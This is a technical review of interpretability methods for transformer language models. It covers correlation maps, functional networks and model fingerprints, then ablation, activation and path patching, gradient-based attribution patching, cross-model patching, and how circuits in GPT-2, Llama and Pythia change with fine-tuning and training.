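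The maps contain information about how well the model predicts a text, but this may have little to do with routing. A map of one GPT-2 layer gives a predictor 589,824 numbers, while a single activation vector gives it 768. A predictor could also partly infer a text's length from its map. The texts were between 256 and 1,024 tokens long, and if tokens were independent, the sampling error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.06 for the shortest texts and 0.03 for the longest. Knowing the length could help predict perplexity, which tends to be lower for longer texts because the model has more context. Each map also covers only one layer, so it can't show how information moves between layers.

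Parts of the maps stay stable across texts. Zheng and colleagues averaged the maps of two Qwen2.5 models and called the 50 neurons with the most connections hubs. Nearly 40 of these were hubs for every text. Average maps for ten academic subjects also correlated at more than 0.9 with each other. The maps for mathematics, physics and engineering correlated at more than 0.98 with one another but below 0.95 with the map for law.

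To test whether hubs matter, they set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero (only nine neurons in the smallest model) and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while removing the most active neurons lowered it by at least 20%. Removing hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest of five models and 69.8% in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. If the last figure is a relative drop and the largest model normally gets about 80% right, its accuracy fell to about 24%, roughly what guessing would give.

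Comparing the hubs with highly active neurons makes this a better test than using random controls alone. But when performance collapses completely, it is hard to tell what the hubs do. A few coordinates may make up most of the stream vector's length. If one coordinate accounts for three quarters of the squared length, removing it would make the next normalisation step double all the others. The model would then fail even if the hub carried no information about the question.

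Independent component analysis (ICA) identifies groups of neurons instead of pairs. It separates the recorded activity into signals that are as statistically independent as possible, and the neurons that contribute most to a signal form a functional network. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied ICA to the outputs of the MLP blocks in three models. They derived ten template networks from 100 samples of each of four kinds of text: news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. They then searched for similar networks in another 100 samples of each kind.

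Two networks counted as similar if they shared more than 20% of the neurons found in one or both of them. Two networks of 30 neurons each would need to share at least 11. Even by this lenient standard, the total number of matches fell from 2,716 in GPT-2 to 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks are too few. They may be right, but the evidence for recurring networks so far comes mostly from GPT-2.

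On a news-classification task, masking all ten networks, which made up less than 2% of GPT-2's neurons, lowered its accuracy from 86% to 56%. Masking a random 15% of neurons lowered it only to 85%. Masking one network of 36 neurons reduced accuracy to 57%, while masking another of 72 reduced it only to 85%, so the effect did not depend on size. If the networks masked individually are the same ten, they must overlap heavily, because their sizes add up to about 4% of the neurons. A few neurons shared by several networks could then account for much of the drop in accuracy.

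In the two larger models, accuracy often fell to zero, even on tasks where guessing would get half the answers right. These models had to write out their answers, so a score of zero suggests they could no longer produce usable text, not that they had lost a specific skill. The random control is also too weak, because ICA tends to pick out neurons with strong activity, and Zheng and colleagues found that removing highly active neurons does substantial damage by itself. A fair control would remove equally active neurons from the same layers.

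Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the neurons in the networks and masking the rest. With up to 512 networks, GPT-2 regained its full accuracy on news classification using 1,606 neurons, or 17% of those in the MLP outputs. The attention heads remained intact, so this does not mean that 17% of the whole model is enough.

### Recognising models with a common origin

Much of the same team later developed the fingerprint FNF, which scores two models by their best-matching pair of functional networks. They compared it with CKA on many pairs of models, including these:

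| Pair | Relationship | Fingerprint | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Same base, the second trained on 700 billion more tokens | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5 | Same base, the second trained on 370 million more tokens | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | Weights copied into a deeper model, then trained further | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and a pruned copy | Half the parameters removed | 0.50 | 0.28 |
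| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same series, different sizes | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | Different developers | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B | Different developers | 0.32 | 0.91 |

The fingerprint separates related from unrelated models much better than CKA does. The CKA score is 0.91 for two models from different developers, but only 0.28 for a model and its pruned copy. Every related pair in the table has a higher fingerprint score than every pair from different developers.

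However, the gap between 0.46 and 0.38 is small, and Liu and colleagues treat correlations above 0.5 as strong, which would exclude the two Qwen2.5 models. Models in a series usually have similar training data but need not inherit weights from each other. Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B score 0.58, about the same as Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B, which inherited weights from Mistral-7B. A score in this range could therefore result from either inherited weights or a similar training recipe.

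The score also does not measure how much a model has changed. Llemma-7B had nearly 2,000 times as much further training as Vicuna-v1.5, yet its score is higher.

To test whether two models had a common origin, Zheng and colleagues trained an encoder for each model so that the two maps of the same text would receive similar codes. They then measured how well the codes matched on new texts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different generations of Qwen scored 0.93 to 0.96, and models from different families scored 0.87 to 0.92. The high scores between families suggest that much of each map reflects the text. Later checkpoints of Pythia-160M scored above 0.96 when matched with an earlier one, although their weights had changed by up to 8.7%.

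### Changes measured from a common base

When several models descend from the same base model, researchers can compare how each model's activations have changed from the base, which is more sensitive than comparing the raw activations. If a base activation has length 100 and two variants each add an unrelated change of length 10, the variants' activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though the changes have a cosine similarity of 0.

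Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied four variants of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains a misleading addition, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. One variant learned to keep its attention weights the same in both cases, another its MLP activations, and a third its residual stream. The fourth was trained only on outputs.

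For each variant, Gautam and colleagues averaged the change in activation from the base model at the last token of the prompt. In layer 13, the average changes in the three internally trained variants had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. The average change in the variant trained on outputs had a similarity to the others of close to zero in layer 13, and between −0.22 and −0.45 at the MLP output of layer 28. An ordinary fine-tuned control was also much less similar to the three internally trained variants than they were to each other.

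They then tried to predict the change at layer 13's MLP output from the change at the same layer's attention output. They fitted one linear map to 96 pairs of changes, from 32 prompts in each of the three variants, and report a strong fit, which they interpret as a single linear pathway shared by the three variants. The same procedure gave an R² of only 0.20 for the ordinary fine-tuned model.

Some linear relationship would be expected anyway, because the MLP block reads the attention output of its own layer, and the training methods that target attention weights and MLP activations leave the MLP weights frozen. A small change in the input of a fixed, smooth function changes its output approximately linearly. With 2,560 coordinates and only 96 examples, a linear fit should also work much better when the changes lie along a few directions than when they are spread over many. The contrast with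 ordinary fine-tuning may therefore arise because consistency training makes more concentrated changes, which could happen with or without a common pathway.

The fit for the output-trained variant supports this caution. That variant's change points in a different direction, but its fit was also strong overall, although weaker for individual coordinates. A good linear fit is evidently not specific to the three variants.

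### Layers that partly reverse the previous one

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of layers within a model, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, the vectors from adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second layer removes about 20% of what the first one added. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

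Patrawala and colleagues compared the negative similarities between layers with two null models. The first uses random vectors, whose similarities in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so a value of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero. But a real layer's outputs tend to point in certain directions, and two layers whose outputs tend to point in opposite directions would have a negative similarity even if neither responded to the other. The second null model accounts for this by independently drawing actual outputs from each layer and pairing them. A typical reversal was still about three standard deviations from this model's prediction.

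The pattern comes from training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and began to appear at 21%. It is more common for numbers, dates and punctuation than for ordinary words, and it increases with the amount of preceding text. The MLP blocks do most of the reversing, while attention outputs in different layers tend to agree.

A common cause could still explain the pattern, so they also intervened by multiplying the first layer's contribution by values between 0 and 2 before the next layer received it. The larger the contribution, the more the next layer opposed it, in a nearly linear relationship. An analysis of the layers' responses to small changes suggests that the next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others by about half.

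Correlation maps based on the lengths of outputs ignore direction, so they could show such reversals as cooperation. A map limited to attention heads would also leave out the MLP blocks that do most of the reversing. GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern, so a method that works on GPT-2 small may miss an important part of routing in newer models.

### What this evidence is good for

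The reversal between layers is probably the best supported of these findings as a description of ordinary processing. It recurs in five model families, two null models fail to explain it, and the results of an intervention agree with it. Causes matter less for recognising related models, because a fingerprint is useful if related models reliably score higher than unrelated ones, whatever produces the scores.

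Correlations can also suggest which pathways to test. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one could affect the other. If a map placed the real connections among its top 5%, researchers would need to test only about 475 pairs. Li and colleagues propose using their communities this way, but so far they have recovered known structure and have not found a new circuit.

A shortlist based on correlations should also outperform shortlists made by simpler methods. Removing the hubs that Zheng and colleagues found did more damage than removing the most active neurons, so the correlations there provided information that activity levels did not. For the indirect-object circuit, sorting the heads by layer would have worked better than using correlations.

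## How interventions trace a pathway

Researchers need to intervene on a network to test a pathway suggested by a correlation map. The main methods differ in what replaces a component's activation and in how far the change can spread.

### Ablation with zero, average or resampled values

Ablation removes the information a component provides about the current prompt. Suppose a head's output is a single number, which is 6 when the first name in the prompt is the right answer and 4 when the second name is. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a value that later components never normally receive, so they may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the names. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which removes only the information about which name is right. Resampling replaces it with the head's output on another, randomly chosen prompt, which is always a realistic value but is the same as the original half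 the time.

Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation in GPT-2 small, possibly because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They used mean ablation instead, where the results depend on which prompts are averaged. Every prompt in the indirect-object task repeats a name, so an average over those prompts would still contain the signal that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over prompts with three different names. They averaged separately for each sentence template, so that a given position had the same grammatical role in every prompt in the average.

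### Activation patching in both directions

In activation patching, the researcher replaces a component's activation with its activation from a second prompt, chosen for comparison. *PatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment with two prompts and three runs of the model. In the indirect-object task, the clean prompt could be "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations from the clean one. The third run uses the corrupted prompt, but replaces one component's activation with the saved clean one. If the prediction moves towards "Mary", that clean activation contains information about who gave the bag, or something computed from it.

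Researchers also patch corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether a component's clean activation is necessary for the answer. Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run instead tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that patching in each direction can reveal different parts of the same circuit. In the paper's example, components A and B both feed C, only C connects to the output, and the researcher patches one component at a time.

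| Condition for C to work | Found by restoring a corrupted run | Found by damaging a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B must both be right | C | A, B and C |
| Either A or B is enough | A, B and C | C |

In the first case, restoring A alone does nothing because B still has its corrupted value. In the second, damaging A alone does nothing because B still works.

A restored activation includes the results of all the earlier computation that fed into it in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron brings back the prediction, but restoring the head does not. Restoring activations can therefore identify a point that all the necessary information passes through without identifying the components that put it there.

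Patching the whole residual stream, one layer and position at a time, can show when information moves between positions. Nanda did this in *Attribution Patching* for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. In early layers, only patching the stream at the second mention of the giver restored the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the effect moved to the final "to" without passing through any other position. This locates the transfer but doesn't show what the model has computed by then. The pattern would be the same if one head only copied the giver's name to "to" and a later head detected that the name was repeated.

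A small change to the comparison prompt can alter the result of patching. Ferrando and Voita show this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Earlier patching work had used comparison prompts whose first year ended in "01". They found that the heads important for the original prompts were just as important for these, which makes sense because "00" would still be a wrong continuation. When the first year ended in "00", the heads that compare numbers became less important, so a patching experiment would show their role more clearly.

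### What one patch establishes

Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. Patching one head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises it to 1.0. The patch then restores

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 50%

of the gap. This establishes that replacing this head's activation, on this pair of prompts, changes the logit difference by 2.0. It does not establish that the head carries half of the relevant information. Three other heads might each restore 50% as well, since the shares need not add up to 100%. The opposite patch could also give a different figure. If the head's corrupted activation lowered the clean run's logit difference only from 3.0 to 2.5, the loss would be 12.5% of the gap.

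The result also depends on the measure. If the two names are the only options, logit differences of 3.0, 1.0 and −1.0 give "Mary" probabilities of 95%, 73% and 27%. The same patch then restores 68% of the gap in probability. It restores 100% of the gap in accuracy, because the right name now has the higher probability.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most. Components add to it approximately linearly, and it doesn't change when both names' logits rise equally. But it can increase either because the "Mary" logit rises or because the "John" logit falls. Nanda warns that setting every logit to zero can restore part of the gap. Here, that would give a logit difference of 0 and a score of 25%, half the patch's score. Researchers should therefore check the two logits separately, in case a patch has only disrupted the corrupted run's preference for "John".

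### Separating direct from indirect effects

An ordinary patch does not show how the head's effect reached the output. The head may have raised the score for "Mary" directly, or it may have changed what a later head did. As *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains, patching a component changes the input of every later component that reads from it, while patching a single connection changes the input of only one of them.

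Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate such connections. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, such as the queries of a name mover. It takes four forward passes:

1. Run the comparison prompt and save the sender's activation.
2. Run the original prompt and save the activations of all heads.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's activation from the first pass and every other head held at its value from the second. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
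4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the saved value, and let everything after it respond normally.

The change in the logit difference in the last pass measures the effect of the connection. Holding the other heads fixed in the third pass blocks every route through an intermediate head, but the MLPs still respond, so a "direct" effect here includes routes through them.

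If the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures the sender's direct effect on the output. In the example above, the original prompt would be the corrupted one. Suppose patching the direct connection raises the logit difference only from −1.0 to −0.8, or 5% of the gap, while patching the connection to the name movers' queries raises it to 0.6, or 40%. Most of the head's effect would then come from changing where the name movers attend. The two percentages need not sum to the 50% from the ordinary patch, because the head may also act through other components and the routes can interact.

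Wang and colleagues found the name movers and negative name movers by using the final stream as the receiver. They then worked backwards, using the name movers' queries as the receiver to find the S-inhibition heads.

After finding a connection, researchers still need to test what information passes along it. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the repeated name's identity and its position. To separate them, researchers patched in these heads' outputs from prompts that changed one or both. Reversing the identity signal lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The two effects are nearly additive, which suggests that the signals are largely independent.

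*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) applied the same backward procedure to two tasks in the larger GPT-2 Medium. One was the indirect-object task, and the other required the model to name the colour of an object described in the prompt. Of the 32 most important heads for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both, including most of the heads that copy the answer. The main difference was that inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the wrong name in the indirect-object task, while other heads steer them towards the right object in the colour task.

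Merullo and colleagues checked the second claim by preventing three of the steering heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to what random guessing among the three colours in the prompt would give. When they did the same to random heads in the same layers, accuracy was 49.9%.

Path patching can also test a complete hypothesis about which paths matter. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives researchers a precise format for stating such a hypothesis. They can then patch all the other paths together and reject the hypothesis if the model's behaviour changes too much.

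### Estimating many patches from one gradient

An exact test of each of the 28,512 head-to-head channels in GPT-2 small needs its own forward passes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all connections from just two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the formula

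ΔL ≈ (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e_clean,

where L is the measure, such as the logit difference, and e is the vector that one component passes to another in the corrupted or clean run. The gradient ∂L/∂e_clean gives the rate at which L changes with each number in that vector, starting from the clean run. Multiplying each rate by the actual change and adding up the products estimates the effect of the patch. Nanda calculates that the gradient method would be about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for every head and position in a 100-token prompt on GPT-2 XL.

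The formula is an approximation because it uses the slope at the clean run for the entire change to the corrupted run. Suppose a patch changes how a later head divides its attention between two names. The head's attention weight on "Mary" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the patch moves the score s from 4 to −4. The weight falls from 0.98 to 0.02, a change of −0.96. But the slope at s = 4 is 0.018, so the estimated change is 0.018 × (−8) = −0.14, about 15% of the actual change.

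*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes such flat regions as a known failure of EAP. A variant, EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. With five points placed by the midpoint rule that *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses, the estimate in this example is −0.97, which is almost exact.

EAP can also overestimate effects. Syed and colleagues compared it with exact patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two, and its scores were only weakly related to those from exact patching, with an R² of 0.27. Nanda found the gradient estimate reasonably accurate for the outputs of individual heads in GPT-2 small, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block, where a patch makes a much larger change. The method fails completely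 if L measures the distance from the clean run's output. That distance is at its minimum in the clean run, so the gradient is zero and every connection appears unimportant.

An inaccurate estimate may still rank connections well enough to be useful. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this by keeping only the highest-ranked connections and replacing everything else with activations from comparison prompts. They repeated this for circuits of different sizes and averaged how far each circuit's share of the full model's logit difference was from 100%. The table gives their results for the indirect-object task; the best possible score is 0.

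| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested | not tested |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Exact patching did surprisingly poorly in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Mueller and colleagues point out that they used fewer examples for it because it is slow. It also measures the effect of each connection separately, whereas the test removes many at once. Gradient estimates also treat connections separately, though, so this can't be the whole explanation. For larger models, estimating effects with gradients and then patching the highest-ranked connections exactly seems a sensible compromise, and Syed and colleagues recommend a similar sequence.

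### Patching from one model into another

Cross-model patching replaces an activation in one model with an activation from another model run on the same prompt. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to find out which part of a circuit accounts for the better performance of fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. The researcher runs the base and fine-tuned models, then runs the base model again with one component's activation replaced by that of the same component in the fine-tuned model. The base model takes the place of the corrupted run. If the logit difference is 1.0 in the base model, 3.0 in the fine-tuned model and 1.5 after the patch, the patch closes 25% of the gap.

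Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio in *Weight Patching* to study how models follow instructions. A single next token often isn't enough to tell whether a model is following an instruction, so they measure how closely an internal vector aligns with a direction they associate with instruction-following.

A large effect does not mean that fine-tuning changed the component. If fine-tuning changed only layer 0, patching a head in layer 8 might still restore much of the gap, because the head's input differs between the models. Sun and colleagues therefore also transplant a component's weights into the base model, which then computes the activation from its own input. If only layer 0 had changed, transplanting the head's weights would have no effect. If a component's activation restores much of the gap but its weights restore little, the component is probably passing on a change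 made earlier, although its new weights might also depend on inputs that only the fine-tuned model provides.

A patch can replace just part of an activation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) replaces only the part that lies along the few directions in which the base and fine-tuned models differ most. The two models must still share coordinates, which independently trained models do not.

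Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, addresses that case by learning a rotation for each model. The rotations should place the information that affects behaviour in the same k coordinates. If h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states of the two models, the intervention gives model 1 the new state

h₁′ = Q₁⁻¹ [ (I − D)Q₁h₁ + DQ₂h₂ ].

Q₁ and Q₂ are the learned rotations, which may also rescale the states. D keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, while I − D does the reverse. The formula rotates both states, replaces model 1's k chosen coordinates with model 2's, and rotates the result back.

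Grant tested the method mainly on small networks that are shown a number of objects and must then produce the same number of responses. Suppose model 1 has been shown three objects and model 2 has been shown five. If the intervention transfers model 2's count to model 1, model 1 should produce five responses. Training adjusts the rotations so that transfer works in both directions and between two states of the same model. The final score is the accuracy on new cases in the direction where accuracy is lowest.

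Model stitching, which replaces the whole hidden state, is easier to pass than Model Alignment Search because it can succeed with information that the first model contains but never uses. Model Alignment Search can also reveal differences that similarity scores miss. When Grant compared recurrent networks with transformers, the CKA and RSA scores for their hidden states were higher than the poor transfer between them would suggest. The transformers recompute the count from earlier tokens at every step, so replacing one hidden state does not give them a new count.

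Successful transfer shows that both models can use the same information at that point in the computation. Because the rotation applies to the whole hidden state, the result does not identify which heads put the information there. Grant also acknowledges that the exchanged coordinates may include irrelevant information.

### Tracing contributions within a single run

Contribution tracing lies between correlation and intervention. It uses the model's weights and equations to calculate what each component added to the stream in one recorded run. But it does not change the run, so it can't measure how the rest of the network would respond if one of those contributions were missing.

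Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes start from the fact that each vector y in the stream is a sum of incoming vectors. For each incoming vector z, they calculate

proximity(z, y) = max( ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁, 0 ),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The importance of z is its share of the total proximity. For example, if (3, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (4, 0), their proximities are 2 and 0. The first vector gets all the importance, even though the second supplied a quarter of the first coordinate and cancelled the other. A vector that points in exactly the opposite direction to the sum always scores 0, so the method may overlook components that mainly remove something. It also treats attention weights as given, which means that it can show what a head moved but not why the head attended there.

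In the table above, information flow routes did worse than a random ranking in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but they did better than random in most of Mueller and colleagues' other tests. Part of the disadvantage comes from the test, because including components that are necessary for both kinds of prompt adds little to the routes' score.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method for tracing why a head attends where it does. Before the softmax, a head's attention score between positions i and j is xᵢᵀΩxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the stream vectors at those positions and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. A standard decomposition splits Ω into separate directions, so the score is a sum of small contributions, each from one earlier component along one direction. Franco and colleagues treat each contribution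 as a candidate signal.

ACC++ removes the strongest signals from this calculation one at a time, recomputing the attention weight after each removal until it falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the heads that supplied those signals. Each removal changes only the calculation of a single attention weight, not the running model, so later components never respond to it. In separate experiments, Franco and colleagues ablated some of the signals in the running model, which often had a measurable effect on the indirect-object task.

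Franco and colleagues found that the same head can be used in two types of prompt but receive different signals in each. In GPT-2 small, the circuits they traced fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, while in the prompt about Mary and John it is the first. Name mover head 9.9 copies the answer in both cases, but the combined signals entering its query had a negative cosine similarity when the researchers compared a representative circuit from each group. Comparing only which heads belong to each circuit would not show this difference.

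When the answer is the second name, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". When the answer is the first name, head 9.9 appears to rely on more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions are less certain than the difference between the signals, because a language model wrote them from examples of text where each signal was strong. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that matched such examples significantly better than random text.

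## What interventions show about models that share weights

A fine-tuned model that does better at a task than its base model may use the same circuit more effectively, or it may use a different one. Because the two models' heads correspond, researchers can find a circuit in the base model and test the same heads in the fine-tuned model.

### Whether fine-tuned models keep the circuit

Prakash and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Each prompt lists seven objects in lettered boxes, and the model must name the object in one of them, as in "The coin is in Box M, the map is in Box T ... Box M contains the". Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on user conversations, is hardly better at this than Llama-7B. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B are much better, although they were fine-tuned only on arithmetic. Goat's fine-tuning used LoRA, while FLoat's could change all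 the weights.

Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, made up of four groups. Structure Readers collect information about each box from the text. Position Detectors use this information to find the correct object's position in the list, Position Transmitters carry that position to the final token, and Value Fetchers then attend to the object and copy it. The researchers kept these 72 heads in each of the four models and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, leaving the MLP blocks intact.

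| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads only | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less, far below the 14% expected from guessing among the seven objects. This control is easy to beat because it mostly shows that a model with so few heads normally can't do anything.

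The 0.89 for Goat also overstates how complete the base circuit is. Goat is 16 points more accurate than Llama, and the base circuit's 72 heads alone provide only seven of those points. When Prakash and colleagues ran new searches on Goat and FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original 72. The added heads had the same roles as the old ones, so the circuit seems to have grown without changing how it works.

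When cross-model patching replaced the Value Fetchers' outputs in Llama with those from Goat or FLoat, Llama's accuracy rose to that of the fine-tuned model. Replacing the Position Transmitters' outputs produced a smaller but substantial gain. Llama's later layers can therefore already use the better signal. But the Value Fetchers in Goat also receive better position information, so the patch doesn't show that fine-tuning improved those heads themselves.

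Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms. Their evidence supports this for heads and groups of heads, but it provides little information about single connections. The test keeps 72 heads and every connection among them, so the circuit would still pass if fine-tuning made a Value Fetcher depend on a different Position Transmitter.

### The same nodes with different edges

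Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, compared connections as well as components. They treated a circuit as a graph with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the connections between them as edges. They also chose arithmetic tasks that the base models did badly. Pythia-1.4B solved 18.3% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 before LoRA fine-tuning and 80.5% after it. For least common multiples, its accuracy rose from 18.8% to 92.8%.

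At the start of fine-tuning and at ten later checkpoints, they scored every edge with EAP-IG, the gradient estimate of patching effects, and kept the top 5%. They then calculated a change rate for nodes and another for edges,

Δ = (1/n) · Σₜ (number that changed from checkpoint t to t + 1) / S₀,

where n is the number of steps between checkpoints and S₀ is the number of nodes or edges in the first circuit. For addition and subtraction, number sequences and least common multiples, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. In absolute numbers the difference is much larger, because a circuit has many more edges than nodes. If the first circuit had 200 nodes and 10,000 edges, and 10 nodes changed at each step, a ratio of two to three would mean that 1,000 to 1,500 edges changed as well.

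The number of changes fell as accuracy levelled off. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, and the first layers hardly changed. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, under two other adapter methods, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

The circuits' nodes largely match but particular edges differ, much as two correlation maps can agree overall but differ in particular entries. An edge's score estimates how patching that edge would affect the output, so a changed edge, unlike a changed correlation, is evidence of changed influence. The evidence for any one edge is still indirect, because Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whole circuits, which reproduced more than 70% of the full model's performance, and did not patch the changed edges one by one.

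Comparing nodes with edges is also not entirely fair, because a node leaves the circuit only when it loses its last edge. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, so its graph has about 410 nodes and, if connections into queries, keys and values count separately, about 230,000 edges. The top 5% is nearly 12,000 edges, or about 28 per node, so a search could return quite different edges and still include most of the same nodes. Edges near the cutoff can also enter or leave the circuit after a tiny change in score.

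A good baseline would be the number of edges that change when a researcher searches the same checkpoint for a circuit twice, using different problems. Wang, Hu and colleagues ran a similar test, altering 10% to 90% of the problems. The circuits changed much less in the pretrained and fine-tuned models than in a model with random weights, but they didn't correct their change rates for this variation.

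The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Llama-7B could already track entities fairly well before fine-tuning, whereas Pythia-1.4B got most of the arithmetic wrong, so a faithful circuit in the untuned Pythia model mostly reproduces wrong answers. Training that creates an ability should change more connections than training that improves an existing one. Llama's circuit may also have been partly rewired, since a comparison that counts only heads can't detect changed connections.

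The changed edges seem to matter for learning. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B again, giving more adapter capacity to the five layers with the most edge changes. The model reached 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. The gap was larger for number sequences (92.2% compared with 81.7%) and smaller for multiplication and division (96.0% compared with 95.5%). These results support the choice of layers, but they can't confirm the role of particular edges within them.

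Checkpoints from pretraining provide a clearer case of rerouting. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". It gets credit only if it is right on both. For each head, they measured necessity, the share of the preference for the right verb that disappears when the head's average output replaces its actual output. They also measured sufficiency, the extent to which swapping the head's output between the two sentences swaps the model's verb preferences.

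At step 2,000 of 143,000, nearly all the information about number travelled through heads 7 and 2 in layer 15. By step 18,000, head 7 in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end, when it was 67% necessary and 68% sufficient by itself. Head 2 in layer 15 was still a weaker second route.

Accuracy meanwhile fell slightly, from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end, or eight more errors on 192 pairs of sentences. The average difference in log probability in favor of the right verb rose from 3.21 to 3.48. Anyone testing only the model's behavior would have had little reason to suspect that the main route had moved. The late errors occurred when the second noun had the opposite number from the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets", but it isn't clear that the new route caused them.

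Many of the neurons that supply the heads stayed the same. At step 8,000, it took 42 neurons at the subject to reach at least 50% necessity and sufficiency. At step 18,000, it took 21, all of them among the earlier 42, and 18 of these were still in the set at the end. Path patching showed that neurons that had acted mainly through head 7 in layer 15 gradually came to act through head 7 in layer 13. Interventions on the neurons and on their paths to the heads therefore confirm that the same components acquired a different connection.

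The new route also allows an extra stage of processing. A Pythia head can't affect the MLP block in its own layer, so a head in layer 15, the last, can affect only the output. A head in layer 13 can also pass information to the MLP blocks in layers 14 and 15. Yao and colleagues built a small circuit for the final model from the layer 13 head and 18 neurons, eight of them in layers 14 and 15. The circuit was 78% necessary and 83% sufficient, and it worked almost as well on sentences from Wikipedia.

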